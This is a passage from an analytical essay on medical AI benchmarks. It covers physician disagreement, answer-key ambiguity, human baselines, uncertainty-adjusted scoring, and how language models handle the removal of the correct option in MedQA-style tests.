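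The result for genuine uncertainty is surprising, and Borgohain and Mariathas count it as evidence against clinical ambiguity as the main source of disagreement. It probably doesn't carry over to MedQA, because the HealthBench physicians judged whether a response met a criterion and did not have to choose a diagnosis. Two physicians who disagree about whether a patient's pneumonia is bacterial or viral could readily agree that a response should mention both possibilities, but a single-best-answer question would make them choose different answers. Many of the HealthBench criteria probably concerned whether a response acknowledged this kind of uncertainty, since the overall disagreement rate in these 8,526 cases is 19.2%, the same as in HealthBench's group of conversations about hedging.

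The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criterion, and HealthBench applies different criteria to different kinds of conversation. The criterion explains about as much of the disagreement as the uncertainty category does, so some of the gap between 13% and 28% may come from criteria that are harder to apply.

Physicians can disagree about a grade even when the medicine is settled. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade models' answers to questions from medical students' flashcards. Each question asked for one missing word or phrase, and the physicians could see the official answer. Their agreement on which answers were correct averaged only 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha. The questions left little room for clinical ambiguity, so much of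 the disagreement was probably about how complete or precise an answer must be. Some of the disagreement in HealthBench likely has the same cause.

### Tests that could separate error from ambiguity

The obvious way to tell whether a physician was wrong is to find out what the patient turned out to have. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test for triage. It compared the urgency level staff gave adult patients on arrival with the care those patients later received, across 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments. By that standard, staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the visits and recognised only 66% of the critically ill patients.

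An outcome shows what was wrong with the patient, but the physician may have had no way of knowing it at the time. If one in ten patients with a given set of symptoms is seriously ill, a physician who sends them all home will be "wrong" one time in ten, although the decision was equally good or bad each time. Outcomes are even less useful for judging treatment, because nobody sees what the other choice would have done. A patient who recovers after an appendectomy might also have recovered on antibiotics. Laboratory confirmation depends on judgement too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that in dermatology even the microscopic examination of tissue, the usual gold standard, reaches only moderate agreement.

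When a vignette leaves out information, researchers can add it and ask the physicians again. If the physicians then agree, the missing information caused the disagreement. This wouldn't show that anyone was wrong about the original vignette, since each physician may have made a reasonable assumption about what was missing. If physicians have all the facts and still disagree, the cause could be error or ambiguity, but not missing information.

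Discussion is a good way to catch oversights. In the breast study, two of the three experts at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer on one slide, and the panel confirmed it when they met. But the experts had to agree on one diagnosis for every slide, so they would have reached a consensus even on borderline slides. A junior physician may also defer to a senior one, much as some of the physicians who re-marked MedQA may have deferred to the answer key.

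*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to get some of the benefit of discussion with less of the pressure. Four people labelled 500 items by whether one sentence follows from another, and explained each label. They then saw all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations anonymously, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without having to agree on a single answer. If people reject their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. If they accept a colleague's label although they chose a different one, both are probably legitimate. In the appendicitis example, the six surgeons could say whether the case for antibiotics was sound without having to change their own answer. The method would still fail if all the judges shared the same outdated belief, and a well-written explanation can make a bad answer look reasonable.

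Asking the same physician twice shows how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. Forty-nine pathologists read the same 60 breast slides again at least nine months later:

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement between pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

When rereading a slide, pathologists agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with one another, so most of the disagreement can't come from fixed differences of opinion, such as one pathologist always using a lower threshold for atypia. A borderline slide would produce this result, but so would a tired or careless reader. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a physician who learned the wrong rule will keep repeating the mistake. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain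 and Mariathas suggest, from the atypia figure, that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the variation they couldn't explain, but this is little more than a guess because atypia is an extreme case.

Finally, researchers can compare specialists with generalists. If specialists agree with one another and generalists don't, the generalists are probably making mistakes. In the breast study, pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the expert panel's diagnosis 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* found good agreement on some lesions, such as high-grade DCIS, and poor agreement on others, and recommended standard criteria and specific training. Training would reduce the disagreement, but it might do so by teaching everyone the same convention.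 There is no evidence that the expert panel's categories predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did.

These tests are more useful in combination. An answer is probably an error if the physician who gave it withdraws it on a second look and specialists unanimously reject it. If physicians repeat their answers months later and accept each other's reasons, and specialists are just as divided, the case is probably ambiguous. None of the studies here applied all of these tests to the same cases, and doing so for a benchmark of 1,273 questions would be expensive.

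### Noise to average away or information to keep?

Benchmark developers who can't run these tests usually treat disagreement as noise and take the majority answer. There is good evidence that pooling physicians' opinions improves diagnosis. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,572 teaching cases on an online platform where physicians and medical students submit ranked lists of diagnoses. A list counted as correct if its top three included a diagnosis that the case's author had in mind. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time. Combining the lists of nine people, with more weight given to higher-ranked diagnoses, raised accuracy to 85.6%.

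On 166 cases, specialists working in their own field scored 66.3% and individual non-specialists scored 63.9%, but pairs of non-specialists whose answers were pooled scored 77.7%. Combining opinions could not have helped this much if most of the disagreement had been between equally good answers, so many of the individuals must have missed something that others noticed.

The cases and the scoring favored this result, however. Users could flag unclear cases, which the platform then revised or removed, and the case author's own diagnosis served as the key. The pooled list kept three diagnoses, and when only the top one counted, the accuracy of nine-person groups fell to 70.3%. When each person also contributed only one diagnosis, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

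Averaging physicians' answers is also misleading when there is no single right answer. Suppose 60% of physicians would choose surgery for the appendicitis patient and 40% would choose antibiotics, and both choices are defensible. A majority of a nine-physician panel would choose surgery about 73% of the time, and a majority of a 101-physician panel about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the answer key much more stable without making antibiotics any less defensible.

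Plank (2022), a language processing researcher, argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* for keeping legitimate disagreement between annotators. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. The term covers ambiguity, uncertainty, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers, but not errors such as lapses of attention. Two common remedies, majority voting and deleting the items people disagree on, both discard this variation. Plank concedes that the problem of telling errors from meaningful variation remains unsolved.

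Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested whether the discarded information is useful. They used 27,665 social-media posts that 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They trained one model to predict the majority label, and another to predict each person's label separately and take a majority only at the end. The second model matched the human majority slightly better, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It also predicted more accurately which posts people would disagree about. On a second dataset, about emotions, it did better on some emotions and worse on others.

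Hate speech is an easy case for this side of the argument, because no test can show that a post was hateful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that majority votes on such questions tend to erase the views of minority groups. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. On a panel of eight American physicians and one British physician, the Americans would outvote the British physician on when to scan an older smoker for an aortic aneurysm, although the British physician may be following British practice correctly. But on many medical questions the minority is wrong, and a benchmark that treated every dissent as a legitimate alternative would give models credit for dangerous mistakes.

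Plank's most practical recommendation is to publish every person's label, ideally with their reasons and background, whereas MedQA was published with only the answer key. Publishing every label doesn't require anyone to decide first whether disagreement reflects ambiguity or error. Researchers who consider the dissent noise can still use the majority label, and others can check whether the dissenters were specialists, followed another country's guideline or misread the vignette.

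## What does it mean when a model scores higher than physicians?

A model can outscore physicians on a single-answer test because it knows more medicine, or because it agrees with the answer key more often on questions where physicians reasonably differ. The score looks the same in both cases. The source of the human score also matters, since in published comparisons it sometimes comes from medical students, a single rater or an older paper.

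### A test with 20 contested questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every physician answers the same 80 correctly. On the other 20, physicians split 60/40 between two defensible options, as they might over surgery and antibiotics for uncomplicated appendicitis. Each question still needs one correct answer, so the question writers pick the majority's option on 15 of the 20 and the minority's on 5.

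The average physician earns 80 points on the clear questions. On the 15 questions where the answer key matches the majority's answer, 60% of physicians choose the keyed answer, which adds 15 × 0.6 = 9 points. On the other 5, 40% choose it, which adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. The average physician therefore scores 91%.

A model that always picks the option most physicians choose matches the key on the 80 clear questions and on the 15 ambiguous ones where the key is the majority answer, so it scores 95%. A second model that has learned the test's keys, either from leaked questions or by picking up the key writers' preferences, scores 100%. A developer could truthfully announce that both models outperform physicians. But every physician in the example gave a defensible answer to every question. If the test accepted both defensible options on the ambiguous questions, the physicians and the two models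 would all score 100%.

A large panel of physicians who voted on each question would also score 95%, so the plurality model outscores individual physicians by the same margin as the panel would. Any one physician sometimes chooses a minority answer, and voting removes those choices. Language models learn from the writing of many people, so they may well lean towards the majority view.

The size of the lead depends on the share of contested questions (a), the majority's share of physicians on those questions (p), and the share of contested keys that follow the majority (q):

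lead over the average physician = a × (1 − p) × (2q − 1)

In the example, the lead is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 points. If the question writers had followed the majority on all 20 questions, the lead would double to 8 points, although nobody's knowledge would have changed. The plurality model's lead over individual physicians grows as the key follows majority opinion more closely.

If the minority physicians were instead simply wrong, the 5 keys that follow them are label errors. The average physician is then right on 80 + 20 × 0.6 = 92 questions, the plurality model is right on all 100, and the model that learned the keys is right on 95, despite its perfect published score. The plurality model's lead over the average physician is real and twice as large as in the published scores. A third possibility is that the question writers knew better than the majority on those 5 questions, in which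 case the published scores are correct.

| What is true of the 20 contested questions | Average physician | Plurality model | Model that learned the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options are defensible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The majority is always right | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| The key is always right | 91% | 95% | 100% |

The table shows the share of questions each would truly get right. The published scores would be 91%, 95% and 100% in every row, so we can't use them to work out which row applies.

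### Scoring against many possible keys

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single answer key with many simulated ones. It distinguishes between uncertainty that more or better labelling would remove and uncertainty that remains because the case contains too little information.

Suppose ten physicians judge the appendicitis case, and six choose surgery. The true split among all physicians might be 60/40, but ten votes are a small sample, and it could easily be 70/30 or 45/55. The method draws a large number of possible splits, 1,000 in the study, from a probability distribution based on the votes. Stutz and colleagues call the shares in each split "plausibilities". In each draw, the option with the largest share serves as the key. A model's credit for the case is the fraction of draws in which its answer matches that key,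 and its average credit over all cases is its uncertainty-adjusted accuracy:

adjusted accuracy = average over cases of the probability that the model's answer is the top option, given what the physicians said

The evaluator also has to decide how far to trust the physicians, a setting called reliability. In a simple version with two options, reliability works like a number of votes. With the observed split fixed at 60/40, the credit for each answer is:

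| Reliability | Credit for surgery | Credit for antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to 5 votes | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Equivalent to 10 votes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to 100 votes | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With a reliability of 10 votes, this method gives the average physician 91.0% on the 100-question test, the plurality model 94.9% and the model that learned the keys 92.5%. The last model loses most of its advantage because it no longer gains points just for agreeing with the question writer. But the plurality model still leads the physicians by about 4 points and gets the highest possible score. As trust in the votes increases, the method turns back into an ordinary majority key. It corrects for an arbitrary or poorly supported key, but it still treats a defensible minority answer as mostly wrong.

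Stutz and colleagues know this and add a stricter measure for cases with several plausible answers. For each draw, the model gets credit only if its set of two or three leading options is identical to the draw's.

They tested this on a dermatology dataset in which a program has to choose among 419 skin conditions using three ordinary photographs. Each dermatologist had supplied a ranked list of possible conditions. The usual way to get an answer key from such lists is to give each condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, add up the points, and treat the condition with the highest total as the correct answer.

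A single answer key can hide disagreement among physicians. In one case, six dermatologists looked at a skin lesion. Two put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four of the others had melanoma somewhere on their lists. On a rough count, hemangioma leads melanoma by about 2.8 points to 2.3. Model A's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. If hemangioma were the only correct answer, both models would get full credit. With simulated answer keys, model B scored 1.00 and model A only 0.70, because melanoma ranked first in many of those keys.

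In at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset, the top diagnosis was far from certain. Conventional scoring usually overstated how well the models did. For one model, the share of cases in which its three suggestions included the top diagnosis varied by up to 4 percentage points between the least and most favorable draws, with the same model and photographs. On the stricter set measure, all four models did far worse, and their ranking changed.

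A weakness of the method is that nobody knows the right reliability, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of values. The results also depend on the statistical model. A second statistical model, built directly on the points system, gave model A 0.52 on the lesion where the first gave it 0.70.

The simulated keys also can't show whether the dermatologists disagreed because of ambiguity or error. Stutz and colleagues informally reviewed the least certain cases with two US dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a few cases to mistakes. If these two were right, most of the disagreement in those cases belongs in the first row of the table above, where the minority physicians had done nothing wrong.

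### What "expert-level" meant for Med-PaLM

Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 did much to establish the idea that language models answer medical questions like experts. Their developers compared the models' MedQA scores with those of other models and with a pass mark, but compared the models with physicians on a different set of questions.

Researchers usually quote 60% as the pass mark for MedQA. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 just reached it, with 60.2%. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) then reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, the base model for Med-PaLM. A pass mark is the minimum for a new physician, so reaching it is little evidence of how a model compares with experts.

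For the comparison with clinicians, the researchers used 140 questions that members of the public might ask. One panel of clinicians wrote answers, and nine other clinicians from the United States, Britain and India rated them without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer had only one rater.

| | MedQA score | Answers in line with scientific consensus | Answers that might cause harm |
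|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| Med-PaLM | 67.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Clinicians | not tested | 92.9% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM was Flan-PaLM tuned further on a few example answers. The tuning barely changed the MedQA score, but it raised the written answers from far below the clinicians' level to about the same level on these two measures. The MedQA score therefore did not reflect a difference that the clinicians considered very large. Singhal and colleagues still concluded that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians", a more modest claim than those in much of the later discussion of exam scores.

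In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) report that a version of Med-PaLM 2 tuned only on MedQA's training questions scored 86.5% on MedQA, while the general version scored 85.4%. They found long passages from the test in the base model's training text for only 0.9% of the MedQA questions, which makes leaks less of a concern. But Med-PaLM 2, like Med-Gemini, could still have learned the question writers' preferences from the training questions. In the worked example, learning those preferences would be enough to move a model from 95% towards 100%.

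Physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer questions and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. On the ninth, they judged that the model's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant material. The physicians who wrote the answers had no time limit and could look things up, but they had no particular patient in mind and had seen no examples of what the raters would reward. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median physician answer was about 340 characters long and the median Med-PaLM 2 answer about 790. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model.

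One of the criteria has the same problem as a single answer key. Raters had to say which answer "better reflects the current consensus", and they chose the model's 72.9% of the time. A physician who gave a defensible minority view would lose on this criterion to a model that gave the majority view. Each physician also wrote only one answer per question, so the study could not measure how much physicians differed from one another. Singhal and colleagues list this as a limitation.

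The preference for Med-PaLM 2 was large and consistent, which is good evidence that the model wrote better general answers for the public than physicians did under those conditions. We can't infer from it how physicians would have done on MedQA.

### Whose score is the human baseline?

More recent papers do give a human score for MedQA. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists "human expert" accuracy as 87.0% and reports that the best of 14 models beat it by 7.7 points. The human figure comes from earlier work, though not the original MedQA paper, and has no margin of error, while the models' scores do. The 7.7-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how many experts took the test, what they specialised in and whether they could look things up.

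A model's lead over physicians depends heavily on which physicians it is compared with. The primary care physicians who re-marked MedQA included the keyed answer in their ratings roughly 68% of the time before they saw the key. The best model would lead them by about 27 points. Generalists working quickly are a poor stand-in for experts, but so is a physician score reported without a description of the physicians.

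*From Small to Large* also reports that the best model beat a human expert score of 78.0% on PubMedQA by 3.6 points. According to Singhal and colleagues, the 78.0% comes from a single rater and may be close to the highest score possible on the dataset. The Med-PaLM 2 researchers likewise attributed most of strong models' remaining errors on PubMedQA to noisy labels. A model that beats this baseline may only agree with the original labellers slightly more often than one other person did. The best model did not reach the expert baseline of 90.0% on MedMCQA.

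The label on a human baseline can also mislead. *MedXpertQA* (2025), a harder exam-style benchmark, reports an "Expert (Pre-Licensed)" baseline of about 42% to 46% on different parts of the test, but these "experts" were senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. The baseline often draws on 500 or more answers per question, so it measures their performance precisely. A model that scores 60% has outperformed them, but whether it has outperformed specialists is still unknown.

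### Ten guesses at one diagnosis

The case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* have a better answer key than most exam questions. In each, a physician reasons through a difficult real case, and the journal then reveals the final diagnosis, usually with the test or tissue sample that settled it. Saab and colleagues gave such cases to Med-Gemini and had it rank ten possible diagnoses. Its first choice was correct in 30.7% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was on the list in 72.3%.

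A test that allowed one answer would therefore have marked the model wrong in 69.3% of cases. In 41.6% of cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, and in 27.7% it was missing. A physician deciding which tests to order would find the first kind of failure much less serious than the second.

Even a perfect diagnostician might not score much higher than Med-Gemini's 30.7% on the first choice. Suppose the information available before the final test leaves four possible diagnoses, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A perfect diagnostician would be right 40% of the time with one guess, 70% with two and 100% with four. We can judge Med-Gemini's score only against physicians who read the same text and made the same number of guesses.

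A fair comparison gives the model and the physicians the same number of guesses, because extra guesses can raise a score considerably. If a model lists ten diagnoses and a physician stops after three, the model has seven more chances to be right. In Barnett and colleagues' study of pooled diagnoses, counting the top three diagnoses instead of only the first raised the score of nine-person groups by about 15 points. Graders also have to decide how exact a match must be, for example whether "lymphoma" counts when the final diagnosis is a rare type of lymphoma.

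Allowing longer lists of answers hides real mistakes as well as harmless differences. On the 20 contested questions in the worked example, everyone who could give two answers would score full marks, including a physician whose preferred treatment was wrong. A list of ten loses no points for its nine wrong entries, even if following them up would mean nine unnecessary tests.

The single-answer format suits diagnosis because the patient has one underlying disease, even if nobody can identify it yet. The format is harder to apply to treatment, because no tissue sample can show which option was right.

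### A 2026 comparison with radiologists

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the worked example's assumption on real physicians: that a physician matches the majority about as often as other physicians do. If 60% of experts favor an answer, another expert from the same group should match it about 60% of the time. The researchers compare this to tossing a biased coin. On 100 such questions, an expert has almost no chance of scoring 80% or more. If 90% of experts agree on each question, the chance is 99%.

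Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from a public dataset called CheXpert. Five radiologists had read each X-ray for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority verdict was the answer key. The researchers compared three other radiologists' readings of the same images with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and recent versions of Google's Gemini, and sorted the results by how much the first five had agreed.

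When the five were unanimous, the other radiologists matched the key 95% of the time. When the five split 3–2, the others matched it 63% of the time, close to the 60% expected from the coin toss. The radiologists were presumably just as skilled on both sets of images, so the 63% doesn't measure skill alone.

The comparison with the models changed as well. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the F1 scores were roughly as follows:

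| Agreement among the five radiologists | Other radiologists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.98 | about 0.76 |
| Three of five agree | 0.72 | about 0.76 |

The models scored about the same on clear and contested images, and they outscored the radiologists on the contested ones only because the radiologists did worse on those. The models would look slightly better than radiologists in a study that used mostly contested images, but more than 20 points worse in one that used only clear images.

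Contested cases can therefore hide a weak model's shortcomings, as well as make a strong model look better than it is. In the worked example, a model that chose at random between the two options on the 20 contested questions would score 10 points on them, only one fewer than the average physician. Earlier studies of CheXpert had reported expert-level performance because a model's average F1 score across five findings was 0.60, compared with 0.62 for radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues argue that such near-ties are misleading unless researchers report clear and contested cases separately.

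The reference standard is the opinion of five people who looked at the same image, with no CT scan or later diagnosis to check it against, so it can't show that the majority was wrong. A 3–2 majority is also unreliable. If the true split among radiologists is 60/40, a new panel of five would side with the minority about 32% of the time. Some of the contested groups contained 12 images or fewer.

Support devices are also an odd example of ambiguity, because a pacemaker is either there or not. Radiologists who disagree about one have probably overlooked something or differ about what counts as a device. Some of the drop from 0.98 to 0.72 may be real error. A program can also raise its F1 score by reporting devices too readily. If the key showed a device in 60% of the contested images, a program that reported one in every image would score 0.75.

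The study does avoid a common mistake by keeping the three radiologists separate from the five who set the key. Suppose physicians split 60/40 on a case and a panel of three decides the key by majority. A panel member will match the key 76% of the time, but an equally good physician from outside the panel will match it only 53% of the time, because the member's own vote helped decide the key. An equally good model compared with panel members would face an unfair disadvantage of 23 percentage points.

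*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) deals with this by leaving out one dermatologist at a time and comparing that dermatologist with the models. But this design needs three complete sets of labels, which created a problem with case selection. Of 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, all three considered the photographs usable in 318, and the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's separate diagnoses in only 78 of those. These 78 had more diagnoses per case, less confident dermatologists and a weaker consensus than the other 240. If the coin-toss argument is right, an individual dermatologist will score low on cases like these, and differences in skill will be hard to see.

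### Do MedQA scores predict clinical performance?

Defenders of single-answer tests can reply that a score may be useful even if some answer keys are arbitrary, as long as models that score higher also do better at clinical work. Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025) offers the best evidence for this link. It compares 85 models' scores on 15 benchmarks with 702 results for those models from 168 studies of clinical tasks.

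For each task, Kim and Yoon used Spearman's correlation to measure how well a benchmark's ranking of the models matched the clinical ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. MedQA had the highest correlation, 0.588. Its Kendall's tau, a second measure that is easier to interpret, was 0.520. Ignoring ties, this means that if we pick two models at random, the one with the higher MedQA score also does better on the clinical task about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

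An obvious objection is that the "clinical" results were often exam results too. Multiple-choice questions supplied 66% of them, and many came from quizzes and board exams. But the correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks that people graded, so the shared format does not explain most of it. The type of task made a much bigger difference:

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
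|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from records | 0.28 | 13 |

Some of these figures rest on very few tasks, and each task included only 3.6 models on average. With three models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

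More seriously, tests with no medical content predicted clinical performance nearly as well. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of about 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, about 0.52. Much of MedQA's correlation with clinical performance therefore probably reflects general ability, which varied widely in a sample that ran from small open models to GPT-4. MedQA may also add some information about medicine, but a difference of 0.05 in correlation is weak evidence for that. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores from other scores, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

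The correlation supports using MedQA to narrow down a list of models. A hospital choosing between a model that scores 65% and one that scores 90% can reasonably drop the first before paying physicians to test the second. But the correlation does not support choosing between two models that both score 96%. The study covers papers published up to January 2025, when models differed far more on MedQA than the leading ones do now, and a correlation across a wide range of scores can disappear within a narrow one.

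A correlation also cannot show how good a model is in absolute terms. If every model scored 30 points lower in the clinic than on MedQA, the ranking would be the same and the correlation would be perfect. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 benchmarks and found scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on tests modelled on clinical practice. They conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness. This is compatible with Kim and Yoon's result, but the gap is hard to interpret because 60% of the points on a grading checklist and 90% of the answers on a multiple-choice test are not on the same scale. Gong and colleagues also cite a fairer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when models had to converse with the patient.

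For the same reason, the correlation doesn't show whether models are better than physicians. Kim and Yoon separately estimated that versions of GPT-4 matched or exceeded physicians across the studies, but any flaws in those studies' human baselines or answer keys also affect that estimate. If a clinical evaluation also gives credit for only one of two defensible treatments, a model that follows the majority will outscore individual physicians there, as it does on the 100-question test. The two results would agree, but the model's lead could still be an artefact of the scoring in both.

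## What does a forced choice hide about how models handle uncertainty?

An unsure physician can ask the patient another question, say that two diagnoses are still possible, or admit to not knowing. MedQA requires a model to pick one option, and the scoring script checks only the letter, so the score doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose two models read a vignette about a pneumonia that could be bacterial or viral. One puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 51% and the other at 99%. Both choose "bacterial" and get the same mark, although a patient would want to know how confident the model was.

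The scoring also rewards guessing. A right answer on MedQA earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing, so a random guess among four options is worth 0.25 points on average and a blank is worth 0. If a wrong answer cost c points, a model would gain by declining whenever its chance of being right was below

c ÷ (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a model that loses 1 point for a wrong answer should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold rises to 75%. MedQA has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and a model can't raise its score by abstaining.

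Researchers have altered these tests to see how models respond when the answer should be uncertain. Some changes create real uncertainty about the patient. Others test only robustness, meaning whether a model still answers correctly when only the question's format changes, not its medical content.

### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed the new option as correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step:

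| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, and that the drops suggest pattern matching. This standard is probably too strict. Even for people, recognising von Willebrand disease in a list is easier than being sure that hemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant and protein C deficiency are all wrong. No physicians took either version, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models. The two models built for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

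This result concerns robustness, because the clinician had confirmed that each altered question still had one right answer. The 32 excluded questions are more relevant to ambiguity. Bedi and colleagues don't explain the exclusions, but one likely reason is that another option was also defensible. In the appendicitis example, if surgery is the keyed answer and is removed, antibiotics are still a defensible treatment, so "none of the other answers" is wrong.

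### CLEAR and the humility deficit

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the same substitution on a much larger scale and without a clinician's check. It tested 15 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases that ask "What would you do next?" The open models answered 1,200 questions from each source and the OpenAI models 400.

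The first change was to the number of wrong options. On MedQA, average accuracy fell from 76.6% with one wrong option to 57.4% with four. Most of that fall is expected because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. A model that knows 53% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 76.6% with two options and about 63% with five, so only the remaining 5 points or so suggest that the extra options confused the models.

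The second change was to replace the right option with "None of the above". Guo and colleagues call choosing it abstention, and they define the humility deficit as the gap between two scores:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right option is present − abstention rate when it is absent

With three wrong options, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA abstention | MedQA deficit | JAMA accuracy | JAMA abstention | JAMA deficit |
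|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 18.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 59.0% | 29.2 | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1% | 41.3% | 37.8 | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 78.2% | −16.1 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.3% | 24.4% | 7.9 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.0% | 38.4% | 23.6 | 52.5% | 26.0% | 26.5 |

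A model that chose at random would abstain 25% of the time. When the right answer was missing from the JAMA cases, the average model abstained hardly more often than that.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit grows with model size. On the JAMA cases, this holds for the Llama and Gemma families, but the deficit is nearly flat across the four Qwen 3 models. GPT-5.2 has a smaller deficit than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. The measure also favors inaccurate models, because a deficit can't exceed a model's accuracy. The smallest Llama gets a near-perfect 0.4 by guessing in both conditions. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as the model that abstains least, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2 abstained more than any other model for "None of the above" on the JAMA cases.

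The lack of a clinician's check matters more. If about a third of the altered MedQA questions still had a defensible option, as Bedi and colleagues' exclusions hint, many of GPT-5.2's failures to abstain on MedQA could be reasonable answers. The problem is probably worse for the JAMA cases, which all ask what to do next. Guo and colleagues interpret the low abstention there as a lack of caution in realistic cases, but it could equally mean that the second-best action was still good. They acknowledge that they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one.

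### Why did "I don't know" lead to more wrong answers?

Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the option that let a model avoid the listed answers. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, but "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. The three options differ in meaning, although the researchers treat them as equivalent because each avoids a wrong answer. A model that has worked out that the patient has von Willebrand disease, which isn't on the list, would be wrong to choose "I don't know" instead of "None of the above."

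The more telling experiment let models choose either "None of the above", if they could confidently rule out every listed option, or "I don't know", if they were not certain enough to decide. The models chose "I don't know" on only 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases, while they chose a wrong option on 63%, 52% and 71%, respectively. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

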